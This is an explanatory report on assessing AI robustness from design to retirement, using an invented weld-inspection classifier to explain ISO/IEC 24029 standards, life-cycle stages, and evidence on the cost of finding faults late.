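# Assessing the robustness of an AI system from design to retirement

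## What robustness means and what stages an AI system passes through

Robustness is the ability of an AI system to maintain its performance when conditions change. Developers train and test a system on a limited sample of data, but in use it receives inputs that differ from that sample, such as darker photographs, noisier recordings, rare cases, and sometimes inputs that somebody has altered on purpose. Assessing robustness means finding out how much performance drops on such inputs. The assessment starts at the design stage and continues until the system is retired, because both the system and its surroundings can change.

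Much of the vocabulary comes from the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission (ISO/IEC), which write technical standards together. Their robustness standards concern neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on many adjustable values called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the network's outputs fit a collection of examples.

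An invented example, with invented numbers, helps illustrate the terms. A factory makes steel tanks. A camera above the line photographs each weld, and a neural network labels the photograph "sound" or "cracked", with a confidence between 0 and 1. A human inspector checks the welds labelled "cracked". The developer trained the network on 20,000 photographs that inspectors had labelled, and kept back another 2,000, half of them showing cracks, for a final test. The network labels 96% of those 2,000 correctly.

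### Accuracy, reliability and security

The 96% is the network's accuracy, its share of correct labels under normal conditions. Suppose the share falls to 89% in the dimmest light the factory permits. The performance drop, which measures robustness, is 96 − 89 = 7 percentage points. A rival network that scored 93% in normal light and 91% in dim light would be less accurate but more robust. Robustness is of little use on its own. A network that labelled every photograph "sound" would miss every crack, yet its performance drop would be zero because it would score 50% on this test set in any light.

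Software engineers usually use "performance" to mean speed and efficiency, according to arc42, a documentation project for software architects. In AI it means how well a system does its task, which is the relevant sense here. arc42 also reproduces the definition of robustness from ISO/IEC's quality model for AI systems, which requires a system to stay correct "under any circumstances". No system could literally meet that requirement, because a photograph taken with the lamps off doesn't show the weld, so a usable claim of robustness has to name the circumstances it covers.

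Reliability is a system's ability to keep working over time under stated conditions, including ordinary ones. If the weld computer freezes once a week on normal photographs, its reliability is poor, but its robustness may be fine. The standards are not entirely consistent about how the two properties relate. ISO/IEC (2021) lists robustness and reliability side by side as desirable properties, whereas the later quality model makes robustness a part of reliability. The choice matters little as long as the requirements state which failures count.

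Security includes protection against theft and unauthorised access. A thief who copies the factory's photographs breaches its security but does not affect the network's robustness. Security and robustness overlap when an attacker tampers with inputs. In its guide to robustness under the European AI Act, the Spanish AI supervisor AESIA (2025) says that each depends on the other, because cybersecurity protects the system from attacks that would alter its outputs, and robustness mechanisms have to keep the security measures working over time.

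### The domain and what can disturb it

The first step in naming the circumstances is to define the domain, the set of inputs a system is meant to handle. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2023), a standard on mathematical proof, describes a domain by attributes with set bounds. In one example, a face-capture system needs faces of at least 40 by 40 pixels, typically with more than 70% of the face visible. For the weld classifier, the attributes might be a light level between 300 and 1,000 lux, a camera tilt of up to 10 degrees, and carbon-steel plate between 3 and 12 millimetres thick.

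A perturbation is a change to the input or its conditions against which robustness is assessed, such as a dimmed lamp or dust on the lens.

In-domain robustness concerns unusual conditions that still fall inside the domain's bounds, such as a photograph at exactly 300 lux with metal spatter beside the seam. Out-of-domain robustness concerns inputs, or mixtures of inputs, that the domain does not include, such as a photograph of an aluminium weld. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2025), a draft standard on statistical testing, gives the example of testing a speech recogniser on Austrian German when it was built for the German of Germany. The test gives users an idea of what will happen if they try Austrian German, without making it part of the system's intended use. The best response to an out-of-domain input may not be a correct answer,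 and the draft allows for robustness through organisation, where the system detects such an input and hands control to a person.

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. It can reduce accuracy even when every input is permissible. Suppose the weld classifier's 96% accuracy is the average of 98% on thin plate and 94% on thick plate, which were equally common in the test set. If the factory then wins an order for heavy tanks and four welds in five are on thick plate, expected accuracy becomes 0.2 × 98 + 0.8 × 94 = 94.8%, a drop of 1.2 points with no change to the network.

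An adversarial input is an input that someone has deliberately altered to make the model fail. A supplier who wants bad welds to pass could add a pattern to the image file that is too faint for an inspector to notice but changes the model's label from "cracked" to "sound". ISO/IEC places adversarial inputs under in-domain robustness, which makes sense for slight alterations because the photograph is still within every bound on light, tilt and plate.

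The purpose of a robustness assessment is to learn how the system responds to an undesirable condition. If a developer compares thin and thick plate only to find where the network is weak and improve it, the comparison is performance analysis according to the 2025 draft, even though the measurements can look the same.

### Four properties an assessor can check

"Maintaining performance" can mean that the output must not change, that it may change slightly, or something else. The ISO/IEC texts distinguish four properties.

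Stability means that the output stays the same under a stated perturbation. It suits classifiers because a label either changes or it doesn't. An assessor can ask a closed question, such as whether the label stays the same after a 10% loss of brightness, or an open one, such as how much brightness the photograph can lose before the label changes.

Sensitivity is how far the output moves when the input changes, and it suits networks whose output is a number. If the weld network also estimated the length of a crack, it would be sensible to require that the estimate move by no more than half a millimetre under a flickering lamp, but unreasonable to require an identical figure. AESIA gives the example of an AI-controlled insulin pump, whose doses must stay within the manufacturer's limits. According to a note under the definition in the 2023 standard, a more sensitive network is *less* likely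 to change its outputs when the change in the input is informative. This contradicts the definition and looks like a drafting slip.

Relevance is about which inputs drive the output. Suppose the factory's inspectors used to chalk a mark next to each crack before taking the training photographs. The network could learn to recognise chalk instead of cracks. It would be accurate, and quite possibly stable, on every test photograph from the same collection, but it would fail on cracks without a mark. A relevance check could expose the problem, because the most influential pixels would lie on the chalk instead of the seam. However, ISO/IEC warns that experts can disagree over relevance results, and that two networks with very different results can both be acceptable. It suggests agreeing in advance on a way to settle disputes, such as a vote. The 2025 draft adds that each analysis covers one input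 at a time and is hard to generalise. Relevance checks seem most useful for identifying possible problems, which other tests then have to confirm or rule out.

Reachability concerns which states a system can get into by acting over many steps. The weld classifier only outputs labels, so the property doesn't apply until the factory connects it to a repair robot. The robot then re-welds any seam labelled "cracked", the camera takes a new photograph, and the network labels the seam again. If heat discolours a repaired seam so that it looks cracked, the loop can continue until the robot burns through the plate. This damage results from the sequence of labels rather than any single error. A reachability requirement names the states the system must avoid or attain and the states it may start from. Checking the requirement takes a model of the environment. If each action has one fixed result, the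 check determines whether the system can reach a given state; if chance plays a part, it gives the probability of reaching that state.

### Local and global claims

Any claim about robustness also has a reach, and it is easy to overstate. A local claim holds around one tested input. For stability it looks like this:

f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ with d(x, x′) ≤ ε

Here x is the tested photograph, f(x) is the label the network gives it, d measures how different two photographs are, and ε is the largest difference considered. In the 2023 standard's example, a network has correctly labelled a photograph of a car, and the claim, which applies only to that photograph, is that every rotation of it within 5 degrees also gets the label "car".

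The word "every" matters too, because a test that only samples the neighbourhood could miss a variant that flips the result. AESIA describes such a test for a system that sorts complaints into true and false reports. Assessors randomly change 5% of the words in each of a set of complaints to produce close variants, then look at how the system responds. This is a sensible local test, but covering the whole neighbourhood takes a formal method, a mathematical technique that proves a property over a whole set of inputs, refutes it with a counterexample, or returns no answer.

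A global claim holds over all permitted inputs. ISO/IEC regards such claims as harder to specify, except where each input has a plain meaning. In systems that prevent collisions between aircraft, for example, an engineer can write down which speeds and distances are possible. A single pixel has no comparable meaning, and nobody has a neat formula for "all photographs of welds". There are also far too many possible images to test them all. A colour photograph with n pixels and 256 levels per colour channel has up to 256³ⁿ possible versions. For an image of only 100 by 100 pixels, that number has more than 72,000 digits, while the factory tested 2,000 images.

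Requiring the local condition around every input does not give a global claim either. If a chain of small steps, each no larger than ε, leads from a photograph of a sound weld to one of a cracked weld without leaving the domain, this requirement forces the same label on both. A sensible global requirement allows the label to change near the border between the classes, or takes a different form, for instance that the network never labels a seam "sound" if it has a gap wider than one millimetre. AESIA's guide recommends more extensive local tests to get around the limits of local claims, but these tests only reduce the limits.

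### The stages of the life cycle

ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2022), the standard vocabulary for AI known as ISO/IEC 22989, divides a system's life into stages. For the weld classifier, they would look roughly like this.

| Stage | What happens at the factory |
|---|---|
| Inception | The factory decides whether it wants a trained network at all, and writes down the domain, the perturbations and the largest drops it will accept |
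| Design and development | The developer collects and labels photographs, trains candidate networks and builds prototypes |
| Verification and validation | Testers compare the finished system with its requirements and its intended use |
| Deployment | Engineers install the network on the line, perhaps on a small processor with coarser arithmetic |
| Operation and monitoring | The network labels real welds, and staff regularly test it on recent photographs |
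| Continuous validation | If the network keeps learning, staff test the updated version on both the old data and the new |
| Re-evaluation | The developer repeats the original assessment on the current system and the current domain |
| Retirement | The factory switches the network off and keeps a final assessment for the designers of its successor |

ISO/IEC 22989 applies continuous validation to systems that keep learning in use. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — AI System Life Cycle Processes* (2024), the Indian edition of a 2023 ISO/IEC standard, extends it to systems that do not. This is reasonable because a network with frozen weights can still be given images of new kinds of weld, or images from a camera that has begun to fail.

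Real projects rarely move through the stages as neatly as the table suggests. Stages can overlap, repeat or run backwards, as when a bad test result sends the developer back to collect more photographs. Prototyping is a process rather than a stage, and it happens mostly during design and development. There, according to the Bureau of Indian Standards text, teams may repeatedly write requirements, demonstrate a prototype and refine the requirements. If a prototype misses every hairline crack, the team may well have to reconsider decisions made at inception. Integration, which means connecting the network to the camera, the conveyor and the inspector's screen, is also a process. The same text lists it after implementation and before verification, so it falls at the end of development, though some of the connecting has to wait until engineers install the system in the factory.

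### Verification, validation and the trained model

Verification means confirming by objective evidence that a system meets its specified requirements, and validation means confirming by such evidence that it serves its intended use. If the requirement is 95% accuracy on photographs from within the domain, the network passes verification with its 96%. It could still fail validation if, for example, the cracks that make tanks leak start beneath the surface, where photographs can't show them. The network would then meet its specification without preventing leaks.

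Machine-learning practitioners use "validation" in another sense, which causes a lot of confusion. In ISO/IEC's vocabulary, developers use validation data to compare candidate models and test data to assess the final model. The test data must not overlap with the training or validation data. A developer who reports high "validation accuracy" has picked a good candidate model but has not yet shown that the system serves the factory's purpose.

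A trained model needs more verification and validation than ordinary software. If a programmer writes a rule that rejects photographs darker than 300 lux, a colleague can read the line and see what it does, but the weld network has no such line for cracks. According to the Bureau of Indian Standards text, such a model's behaviour comes from its training data rather than being programmed directly, so the data need checking as well as the program. The model's decisions are also probabilistic, so some will be wrong even when nothing has broken, and a single wrong label is little evidence of whether the model is faulty. Repairs are harder to contain because retraining on dim photographs changes weights that the network also uses for bright ones, so the developer has to test both again.

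The network's performance can also decay while the program stays the same, because the photographs change (data drift) or the correct answer changes (concept drift), for example when a customer starts to reject cracks that it used to accept. Staff can look for data drift by comparing new photographs with old ones. To find concept drift, somebody has to keep inspecting welds by hand and comparing the results with the network's labels.

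## How the ISO/IEC robustness standards are organised by stage

ISO/IEC's series on the robustness of neural networks, ISO/IEC 24029, has three parts. An overview from 2021 surveys the available methods, a standard from 2023 covers mathematical proof, and a draft from December 2025 covers statistical testing. The overview explains how to run a single assessment, while the other two parts assign assessments to particular stages of a system's life.

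### The three parts and their status

The overview is a technical report. It gives background and contains no requirements, so nobody can claim to conform to it. It sorts methods into three groups, and no method in any of them measures robustness as a whole. Statistical methods measure performance on chosen data, for instance how many defective units a production line turns out. Formal methods suit questions such as whether a system always stays within its safety bounds. Empirical methods rely on experiment, observation and expert judgement, as in a field trial, where people try the system in its intended setting. Anyone with the same data can reproduce a statistical result, but two experts may judge the same trial differently, and ISO/IEC considers it usually necessary to combine statistical and empirical methods.

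The 2023 text on formal methods is a full International Standard. In such standards, "shall" marks a requirement, "should" a recommendation and "may" a permission, while "can" only states that something is possible. Under ISO/IEC (2023), a domain *shall* have clearly defined attributes, training data *should* be representative of the data expected in use, and a developer *may* use stability to compare networks. Standards are voluntary, so even a "shall" requirement binds an organisation only if the organisation claims conformity or if a contract or law requires it to follow the standard.

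The statistical part does not seem to have been published yet. ISO/IEC closed the ballot on the draft on 28 April 2026. An undated entry in ISO/IEC's catalogue lists the text as still under development but at the next stage, a final draft registered for formal approval. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a Luxembourg data sheet from July, lists the 24029 series among published standards, but it names no parts, so this listing may refer only to the first two.

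Voting on the draft of the formal-methods standard, ISO/IEC (2022), ended on 4 October 2022, and the standard was published about ten months later. The same interval would put publication of the statistical part around the end of February 2027, but this is a rough estimate based on one precedent. Until that part is published, suppliers may not refer to its text as an International Standard. The committee may also have reworded some requirements after the ballot, so anyone who needs the exact obligations will need the final version.

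Some engineers already work with the published parts. In *Review of EU and international standards*, Mavroyiannos, Gurov and colleagues (2026) looked for standards that could help GuardAI, an EU-funded project on AI in drones, autonomous vehicles and similar devices. They collected 886 published and draft standards from five committees and picked only the overview and the formal-methods standard for in-depth study. Their choice is a weaker endorsement than it seems, because "AI robustness" was one of the four keywords they used to screen titles. They describe the formal-methods standard as a source of testing techniques, although its subject is proof. A team that wants test procedures will find more in the statistical draft.

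### The six steps of an assessment

In the overview, ISO/IEC sets out a typical workflow of six steps. Applied to the weld classifier, with invented numbers as before, it would go roughly like this:

1. State the goals. The team decides what to test, which metrics to use and what result counts as success. The factory wants accuracy to drop by no more than 5 points at 300 lux.
2. Plan the tests. The team chooses its methods, data and edge cases and writes them into a protocol, along with the reasons for them. ISO/IEC refers readers to the plans that medical-device makers write for clinical investigations. The factory decides to photograph its 2,000 test welds again with the lamps turned down.
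3. Conduct the tests, in the real setting, in a simulation or in both.
4. Analyse the outcome with the metrics from the first step. Accuracy falls from 96% to 89%, a drop of 7 points.
5. Interpret the results. Suppose most of the new errors are missed cracks. These are worse than false alarms, because the inspector only checks welds that the network labels "cracked".
6. Decide whether the system has met the goals. A drop of 7 points is more than 5, so it has not, and the team goes back to an earlier step.

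Which step the team should go back to depends on what went wrong. ISO/IEC's examples of corrections are adding goals, changing or adding metrics, measuring other aspects and planning the tests again. All of these change the assessment and leave the network as it is. That makes sense if the test was poor, say because the lamps flickered while the camera took the dim photographs. If the test was sound, the network needs work, and raising the accepted drop to 8 points would only hide the problem. The statistical draft (ISO/IEC, 2025) partly prevents this by requiring the team to fix the threshold before the assessment and justify it in writing. A team could still start a new assessment with a looser threshold, but it would have to explain the change.

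Some faults will remain however often the team repeats the steps. ISO/IEC regards the weakness of deep neural networks against adversarial inputs as a built-in malfunction, which known remedies only partly reduce. If testers have found the pattern that triggers such a fault, the system can at least give a warning when the pattern recurs. For the factory, a warning that sends the weld to a human inspector might be acceptable.

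### Coverage and force at each stage

A team could run the six steps at any point in a system's life, but the other two parts are more specific about timing. The formal-methods standard covers four stages, from design to operation, and the statistical draft covers the same four plus four others.

| Stage | Formal-methods standard | Statistical draft: required ("shall") | Statistical draft: recommended or allowed |
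|---|---|---|---|
| Inception | Not covered | Document robustness goals, metrics and thresholds | Work top-down from the domain (recommended); leave thresholds until development (allowed) |
| Design and development | Recognised features; separability of classes | Describe the data; define the assessment scheme and thresholds | Adjust the risks or the domain (allowed) |
| Verification and validation | Coverage of the domain; impact of perturbations | Compare each part of the domain with its threshold; test perturbations separately where possible, and in meaningful combinations | Keep test data independent of training data (recommended); split the data into regions, with reasons (allowed) |
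| Deployment | Changes of arithmetic | Consider each operation in the network, if the team does an assessment | Assess the effect of new arithmetic or software (recommended) |
| Operation and monitoring | Robustness on the domain of operation; changes in robustness | Regularly test current data against the same thresholds | None |
| Continuous validation | Not covered | Test the updated network on old and new data | None |
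| Re-evaluation | Not covered | Repeat the earlier assessments, if the life cycle includes a re-evaluation | Use different data sets that represent the current domain (recommended) |
| Retirement | Not covered | None | Do a final assessment (recommended) |

The difference in coverage probably arises because a proof requires a network, and none exists at inception. Statistical work can start earlier because a team can choose metrics and thresholds without a network, and it can continue for longer because the team can compare test results as they accumulate over the years.

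A few of the requirements are weaker than they look because they are conditional. At deployment, ISO/IEC only recommends that the team assess a change of arithmetic. The "shall" covers how thorough the assessment must be if the team does one. A factory that moves its network to a small processor with coarser arithmetic could therefore skip the check without breaking a requirement at that stage. Similarly, the re-evaluation requirement does not apply to a factory that plans no mid-life evaluation.

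The final assessment at retirement is recommended but not required. Its main use is to inform the design of a successor, so a factory going back to human inspectors would gain little from it.

The draft is also inconsistent in two places. Its summary lists seven stages, but its text covers eight, because the summary omits continuous validation. Its passage on operation first describes monitoring as something that "can" happen, then requires regular tests. Anyone claiming conformity would have to carry out those tests.

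The statistical draft would also be hard to use alone, because the formal-methods standard is one of its three normative references, documents whose content counts, in whole or in part, as requirements of the draft. The other two are the AI vocabulary, ISO/IEC 22989, and a framework for machine-learning systems, ISO/IEC 23053. The organisation has to identify, document and evaluate risks to robustness at every stage. It can use ISO/IEC's separate guidance on risk management, but it doesn't have to.

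### Top-down and bottom-up

The draft describes two ways to find out which perturbations matter. A team working top-down starts with the intended domain and breaks it into smaller pieces until it reaches specific perturbations. ISO/IEC's example is an autonomous vehicle, whose surroundings divide into weather, lighting and road conditions. For the weld classifier, the light level is one attribute of the domain. The team could ask what changes it and list ageing lamps, voltage dips and sunlight from an open door. It would then describe how strong each effect can get and explain why it expects that.

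A team working bottom-up starts with what has gone wrong. Suppose the factory collects every weld that the network mislabelled over a winter and finds that many of the photographs were taken in the first hour of the morning shift, when moisture from the warm air condenses on the cold lens. Nobody had thought of condensation, so the team adds it to the list of perturbations and humidity to the attributes of the domain.

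ISO/IEC says that both approaches have merits and drawbacks, without listing them. Judging from the example, the main drawback of working top-down is that the team can only derive perturbations it can imagine. Working bottom-up avoids that problem but needs failures to learn from, and by the time a factory has collected them, some cracked welds may have left the factory. It also misses dangerous conditions that haven't occurred yet. Because the weaknesses are so different, most teams would do well to use both.

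ISO/IEC recommends the top-down approach at inception and treats adjusting the risks or the domain during development as typical bottom-up work. It promises guidance on which approach suits each stage, but does not assign either one to any stage after development. The omission is strange for operation and monitoring, because most reports from the field arrive during those stages.

The draft also divides its statistical techniques between the two approaches. The top-down techniques measure performance drops or test the response to a known perturbation. The bottom-up techniques estimate how much change flips a decision, how likely a failure is, or how simple the network's outputs are when plotted as a surface. These techniques fit ISO/IEC's description of bottom-up work rather loosely, because they mostly probe the network itself and don't need reports of past failures. They do match the description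 in one respect, since the team doesn't have to name the perturbation in advance.

### Neighbouring standards

ISO/IEC 5338 is one of several standards that cover matters the 24029 series does not. This life-cycle standard, which the Bureau of Indian Standards adopted, describes the work that surrounds an assessment, such as writing requirements, integrating components and maintaining the system. A project manager could use it to plan who does what, and then use the 24029 series for the robustness assessment.

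ISO/IEC 25059, the quality model that makes robustness part of reliability, adds the term "functional correctness" for what AI developers call performance. A performance drop in the statistical draft is therefore a loss of functional correctness in this model's terms. The model has a 2023 edition, but Portail Qualité also lists it among the standards under development, which suggests a revision is coming.

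ISO/IEC 42119 is a series on general AI testing, which Portail Qualité also lists as under development. One proposed part, 42119-8, covers generative AI, which produces text, images or other content. IDM's *Singapore pushes global GenAI testing benchmark* (2026) reports that Singapore proposed the part and that the responsible committee considered it in April 2026. The part would standardise benchmarking and red teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour, so that organisations could reproduce and compare each other's results. The series could eventually help teams whose systems don't produce a simple label or number.

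DIN SPEC 92001-2, a German specification from 2020, also deals with robustness over the life cycle. Its most useful addition is to separate adversarial robustness, which concerns deliberate attacks, from corruption robustness, which concerns accidental disturbances such as noise. ISO/IEC counts both as in-domain robustness. The German division helps if one department handles security and another handles the cameras, since each can see which tests are its own. A DIN SPEC needs less consensus than a full German standard and has a lower status.

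### What the series leaves out

The most obvious limit is that the title mentions only neural networks. If the factory replaced its network with hand-written rules about pixel brightness, neither the formal-methods standard nor the statistical draft would formally apply. In practice, much of the material would still be useful. The six-step workflow doesn't depend on the type of system, and ISO/IEC says it can be used with other techniques. Measuring a performance drop requires only inputs, outputs and correct answers. Other methods analyse the network's internal structure, so they couldn't be applied to a set of rules.

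A related problem is that a network is only one component of a system. In the overview, ISO/IEC notes that its definition of robustness includes hardware failure, but that the text mainly concerns changes in the input data. If a loose bracket lets the camera point at the floor, the methods can show how the network labels photographs of the floor, but not how likely the bracket is to come loose. The factory needs ordinary engineering checks on the whole installation to find that out.

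Empirical methods have also received less attention than the others. The overview describes field trials, testing after the fact and benchmarking, but neither of the later parts sets out a methodology with requirements for them.

The lack of numerical thresholds is the most serious gap for anyone who wants to compare products. ISO/IEC requires a threshold but leaves the number to the organisation, which must consider the task, the domain, the context and existing good practice. This is defensible, because a single number for all systems would be too strict for some and too lax for others. A drop of 7 points might be harmless in a system that sorts holiday photographs but unacceptable in one that inspects pressure tanks.

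Because suppliers set their own thresholds, a claim of conformity conveys little about how robust a product is. Suppose one supplier sets a threshold of 5 points and measures a drop of 7, while a competitor sets 10 and measures a drop of 9. The competitor's network passes even though its performance fell further. The only safeguard is the written justification, which is useful only if somebody with the right knowledge reads it. A buyer should therefore ask for the threshold, the reasons for it, the measured drop and the test conditions.

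A meaningful threshold may not be possible for two of the techniques in the draft, separability metrics and curvature analysis. ISO/IEC says that teams should use them only to compare networks. They can help the factory choose the more robust of two candidates, but they can't show that either one is robust enough to use on the production line.

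## Deciding where to place checks and what late discovery costs

No project has time for every check, so the team has to choose which ones to do and when. The usual advice is to check early, on the grounds that faults take more work to fix the longer they remain. This is much more true of some faults than others, mainly because some repairs would undo more finished work.

### Which faults send the team back to which stage

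A repair starts at the stage where the fault arose and usually repeats the stages after it. Suppose the weld classifier has been on the production line for a week and keeps mislabelling certain photographs. The fault could have at least four causes.

If the domain lacks a condition, such as condensation on the lens, the team has to go back to inception to revise the domain and thresholds. It then has to photograph welds through a wet lens, retrain the network and run a new round of tests.

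The data may have a gap. The domain allows plate up to 12 millimetres thick, but perhaps hardly any training photographs show plate thicker than 10. The domain description is correct, so the team goes back only as far as data collection.

The model may be brittle, meaning that small changes in the input flip its labels even though the training photographs cover the conditions well. In that case the team keeps its photographs and returns to training, perhaps with a different type of network.

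Finally, engineers may have rounded the network's weights too coarsely when they converted it to run on a small processor. In that case, the trained network is fine, so they only need to redo the conversion with finer rounding. If the processor can't handle finer rounding, the developer has to train a smaller network.

The table gives invented figures, in working days, for repairing each fault after installation.

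| Work to repeat | Missing condition | Data gap | Brittle model | Conversion error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revise the domain and thresholds | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Collect and label photographs | 14 | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| Retrain and choose a network | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Repeat verification and validation | 9 | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| Convert, install and check | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Total | 40 | 38 | 24 | 5 |

All four faults look the same to the inspector, who only sees a wrong label. A team that mistakes a data gap for a brittle model could spend 24 days on retraining and then another 38 on the real repair. Some quick comparisons can help avoid this. If the original network labels the troublesome photographs correctly and the converted one doesn't, the conversion probably caused the error. If both get them wrong, the team can count the training photographs that show the same condition. If there are plenty,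 the model is probably brittle. If there are hardly any, the team should check the domain description to see whether it covers that condition.

These totals overstate what an early check would save, because the team must do some of the work no matter when it finds the fault. If the team had listed condensation at inception, it would still have needed photographs through a wet lens. Finding the fault early would have saved 40 − 5 = 35 days if taking these photographs while the camera was already set up had added 5 days.

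### The origin of the cost curve

The belief that faults cost more to fix the later they are found comes from ordinary software. Barry Boehm, an American software engineer, reported the effect in 1976 and drew a well-known curve of it in his 1981 textbook, *Software Engineering Economics*. Menzies, Nichols and colleagues reviewed the evidence in *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?* (2016) and describe his sources as data on large systems at IBM, TRW, GTE and Bell Labs. For large projects, the curve rises about a hundredfold before the customer receives the software, while for small ones it is flatter. The usual explanation is that one wrong sentence in the requirements can lead to hundreds of wrong lines of code, along with tests and manuals that repeat the mistake.

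McConnell (2001) cites even larger ratios from a 1988 report by Boehm and Philip Papaccio, in which requirements defects cost 50 to 200 times as much to correct in the field as near their point of creation. Boehm was later more cautious. In *Software Defect Reduction Top 10 List*, Boehm and Basili (2001) wrote that repair after delivery is "often" 100 times more expensive than during requirements and design. They said they added "often" because the ratio for small, noncritical systems is more like 5 to 1. They also said that good architecture can reduce the increase in large systems by confining most repairs to small modules.

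There is less evidence for the curve than its fame suggests. Menzies and colleagues traced citations of the effect and found that nearly all led back to Boehm's textbook or related works. They identified nine sources with real project data, including the four in the textbook, but could not obtain the underlying figures for much of this work. A similar chart in a popular textbook by Roger Pressman has an even weaker basis. According to Slashdot, a technology news site, the writer Bossavit traced it to course notes from an internal IBM training programme and found no data to support its figures.

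The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) commissioned *The Economic Impacts of Inadequate Infrastructure for Software Testing* (2002) from the Research Triangle Institute. The report estimated that software errors cost the country $59.5 billion a year, of which users bore more than half, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Software bugs cost billions annually* (2002). Better testing could save more than a third of this by finding errors earlier and more effectively. ThinkAdvisor puts the saving at $22.5 billion, while Accountancy Age's *Poor software costs US economy a fortune* (2002) puts it at $22.2 billion. NIST said that over half of all errors were found only "downstream" in development or after sale.

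According to IT World Canada's *Study*, a news report on the project, the researchers concentrated on two sectors and interviewed four software developers and 98 users in financial services. The cost came to $3.3 billion in financial services and $1.8 billion in car and aerospace manufacturing. Together that is less than a tenth of the $59.5 billion national total, so most of the total seems to come from extending the results to other industries. The headline figures also combine the benefits of finding more errors and finding them sooner. They suggest that poor testing is expensive, but they can't show how much more a given fault costs to repair when it is found later.

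### A test on 171 projects

Menzies and colleagues tested the effect directly, using records from 171 software projects run between 2006 and 2014, many of them for banks, web shops and makers of medical devices. Developers had logged their working time to the minute and recorded the phase in which each defect arose and the phase in which they removed it. The researchers divided the time spent on each reviewing or testing task by the number of defects it removed, then compared the results for defects that arose in the same phase but survived for different lengths of time.

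Repair times hardly rose in later phases. The median requirements defect took 13 minutes to fix in a requirements review, 33 in integration testing and 24 in system testing. The median coding defect took 10 minutes in a code review and 16 in acceptance testing. The only statistically significant increase was for planning defects, whose repair time tripled from 8 minutes in a requirements review to 24 in unit testing, far short of a hundredfold increase.

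This result calls for caution, partly because all the projects used the Team Software Process, a method that relies on personal reviews and peer inspections. Two of the paper's four authors also worked for the institute that developed the method, which they disclose. They argue that the method mainly helps a team monitor its work and doesn't change a project much. This is only partly convincing, since they also list modern development methods among the possible reasons for the missing effect.

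The records also stop at delivery. The authors have a better answer to this objection, which is that the older studies reported steep increases *before* delivery, so the effect should have appeared in the authors' own data too. Its absence counts against Boehm's curve as a general law, but we can learn little from it about the cost of repairs once customers depend on the software.

Their definition of the effect is also demanding, because the time in a later phase had to exceed the sum of the times in all earlier phases. If repair times went from 10 minutes to 15, 20 and 30, the last phase would not qualify, even though the time had tripled. Repair times varied so widely that the statistical tests could easily have missed a moderate rise, and the analysis ignored how severe each defect was. Half the projects lasted 61 days or less, and Boehm and Basili had already suggested a much flatter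 curve for small systems.

The review doesn't rule out that late repairs can cost much more. It includes workshop reports from Toshiba and IBM of late-to-early ratios of 137 and 117 on large projects, as well as NASA data in which some noncritical defects took 1.2 hours to repair early and 1.5 hours late. The evidence suggests that delay can be very expensive in some projects and add almost nothing to the cost in others, so a team has to estimate the cost for its own system.

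### How far the software evidence carries over to machine learning

Late repairs to ordinary software are often cheap because a programmer can change one module and leave the rest alone. A trained network has no such modules, so retraining can affect all of its labels. Collecting photographs is also physical work, which better programming tools do little to speed up. It is therefore reasonable to expect the cost of repair to rise steeply with delay for missing conditions and data gaps, and more slowly for conversion errors, which are closer to ordinary software faults. *Five Fatal Assumptions* (2026) makes a related argument that planning estimates based on earlier software projects are unreliable for AI, where data quality and evaluation can add months to a task that looked simple. This argument is based on experience, without measurements.

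The best-known evidence from machine learning itself comes from *Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work* by Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues (2021). In 2020, they interviewed 53 AI practitioners in India, the United States, and East and West Africa, all working in high-stakes fields such as cancer detection and road safety. They reported that 92% had experienced at least one "data cascade", a chain of events in which an early problem with data causes growing trouble later, and that 45.3% had experienced two or more in a single project.

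Some of the cases resemble a data gap in the weld classifier. Developers trained models for detecting eye disease on clean images, and the models failed in use because of specks of dust. A robotics team lost four months of data because of poor documentation and an unannounced change in the data format. Cascades caused by changes in the physical world, such as a moved camera or a dirty lens, took up to two or three years to appear, almost always after the system had gone into production. By contrast, a team that collected data in a Nordic ocean had written a data plan in advance and kept detailed field notes. A note about the time of a lunch break later helped the team save a large part of the dataset.

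Sambasivan and colleagues consider most cascades avoidable through early action. That is plausible for missing documentation, but less so for a camera that the wind moves two years after installation. Their interviews show that late data faults are common and can be very expensive. But the interviews relied on what practitioners remembered and had no comparison group of similar faults caught early, so a team can't use them to estimate whether a fault found late will cost 3 times as much as one found early or 100 times as much.

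More recent work has mostly examined why projects fail. Chappidi and Singh (2026), in *To Build or Not to Build?*, analysed 91 publicly reported cases in which an organisation abandoned an AI system. The system was already in use in 85% of them, but this figure is high partly because the cases came from a database of public incidents, which rarely includes projects unknown outside the organisation. The researchers therefore also surveyed practitioners, who described 12 abandoned projects, only one of which had reached deployment.

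The survey includes a few examples of late discovery. Two teams had trouble establishing the correct answers for their data, a problem that arises early, but gave up only when they were retraining or evaluating the model. Another team had a similar problem and stopped while it was still defining the task. Most participants had no formal process for deciding whether to go ahead, so there may have been no obvious moment to stop. These cases are too few to estimate how often such delays happen, and Chappidi and Singh did not measure how much work the delays wasted.

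Many failures also have causes that no robustness check would find. *Socio-Technical Anti-Patterns in Building ML-Enabled Software* (2026) draws on 73 videos of practitioners discussing their work and identifies 17 recurring bad practices, most with organisational causes. One practitioner blamed his failed projects on starting to program before he understood the business. Data faults can also enter in more places than before. *Rethinking Data Quality for AI-Driven Systems* (2026), based on interviews, extends the concern from collected data to synthetic data and other models' judgements. If the factory let a second network label its photographs, an error in that network could spread to thousands of training examples before anyone saw it.

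### A rule for deciding whether a check pays

Since the cost of delay varies so much, the team can put its own estimate into a simple rule. A check pays if

p × d × R > C + F

Here p is the probability that the fault is present, d is the detection rate (the probability that the check finds the fault if it is there), and R is the rework saved by finding it now instead of later. C is the cost of the check, and F is the expected cost of false alarms.

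Suppose the factory considers a three-day review of the domain at inception, in which inspectors and maintenance staff look for missing conditions. The team thinks there is a 20% chance that an important condition is missing and a 70% chance that the review would find it. The figures above imply that finding it at this stage would save 35 days, so the expected saving is 0.2 × 0.7 × 35 = 4.9 days.

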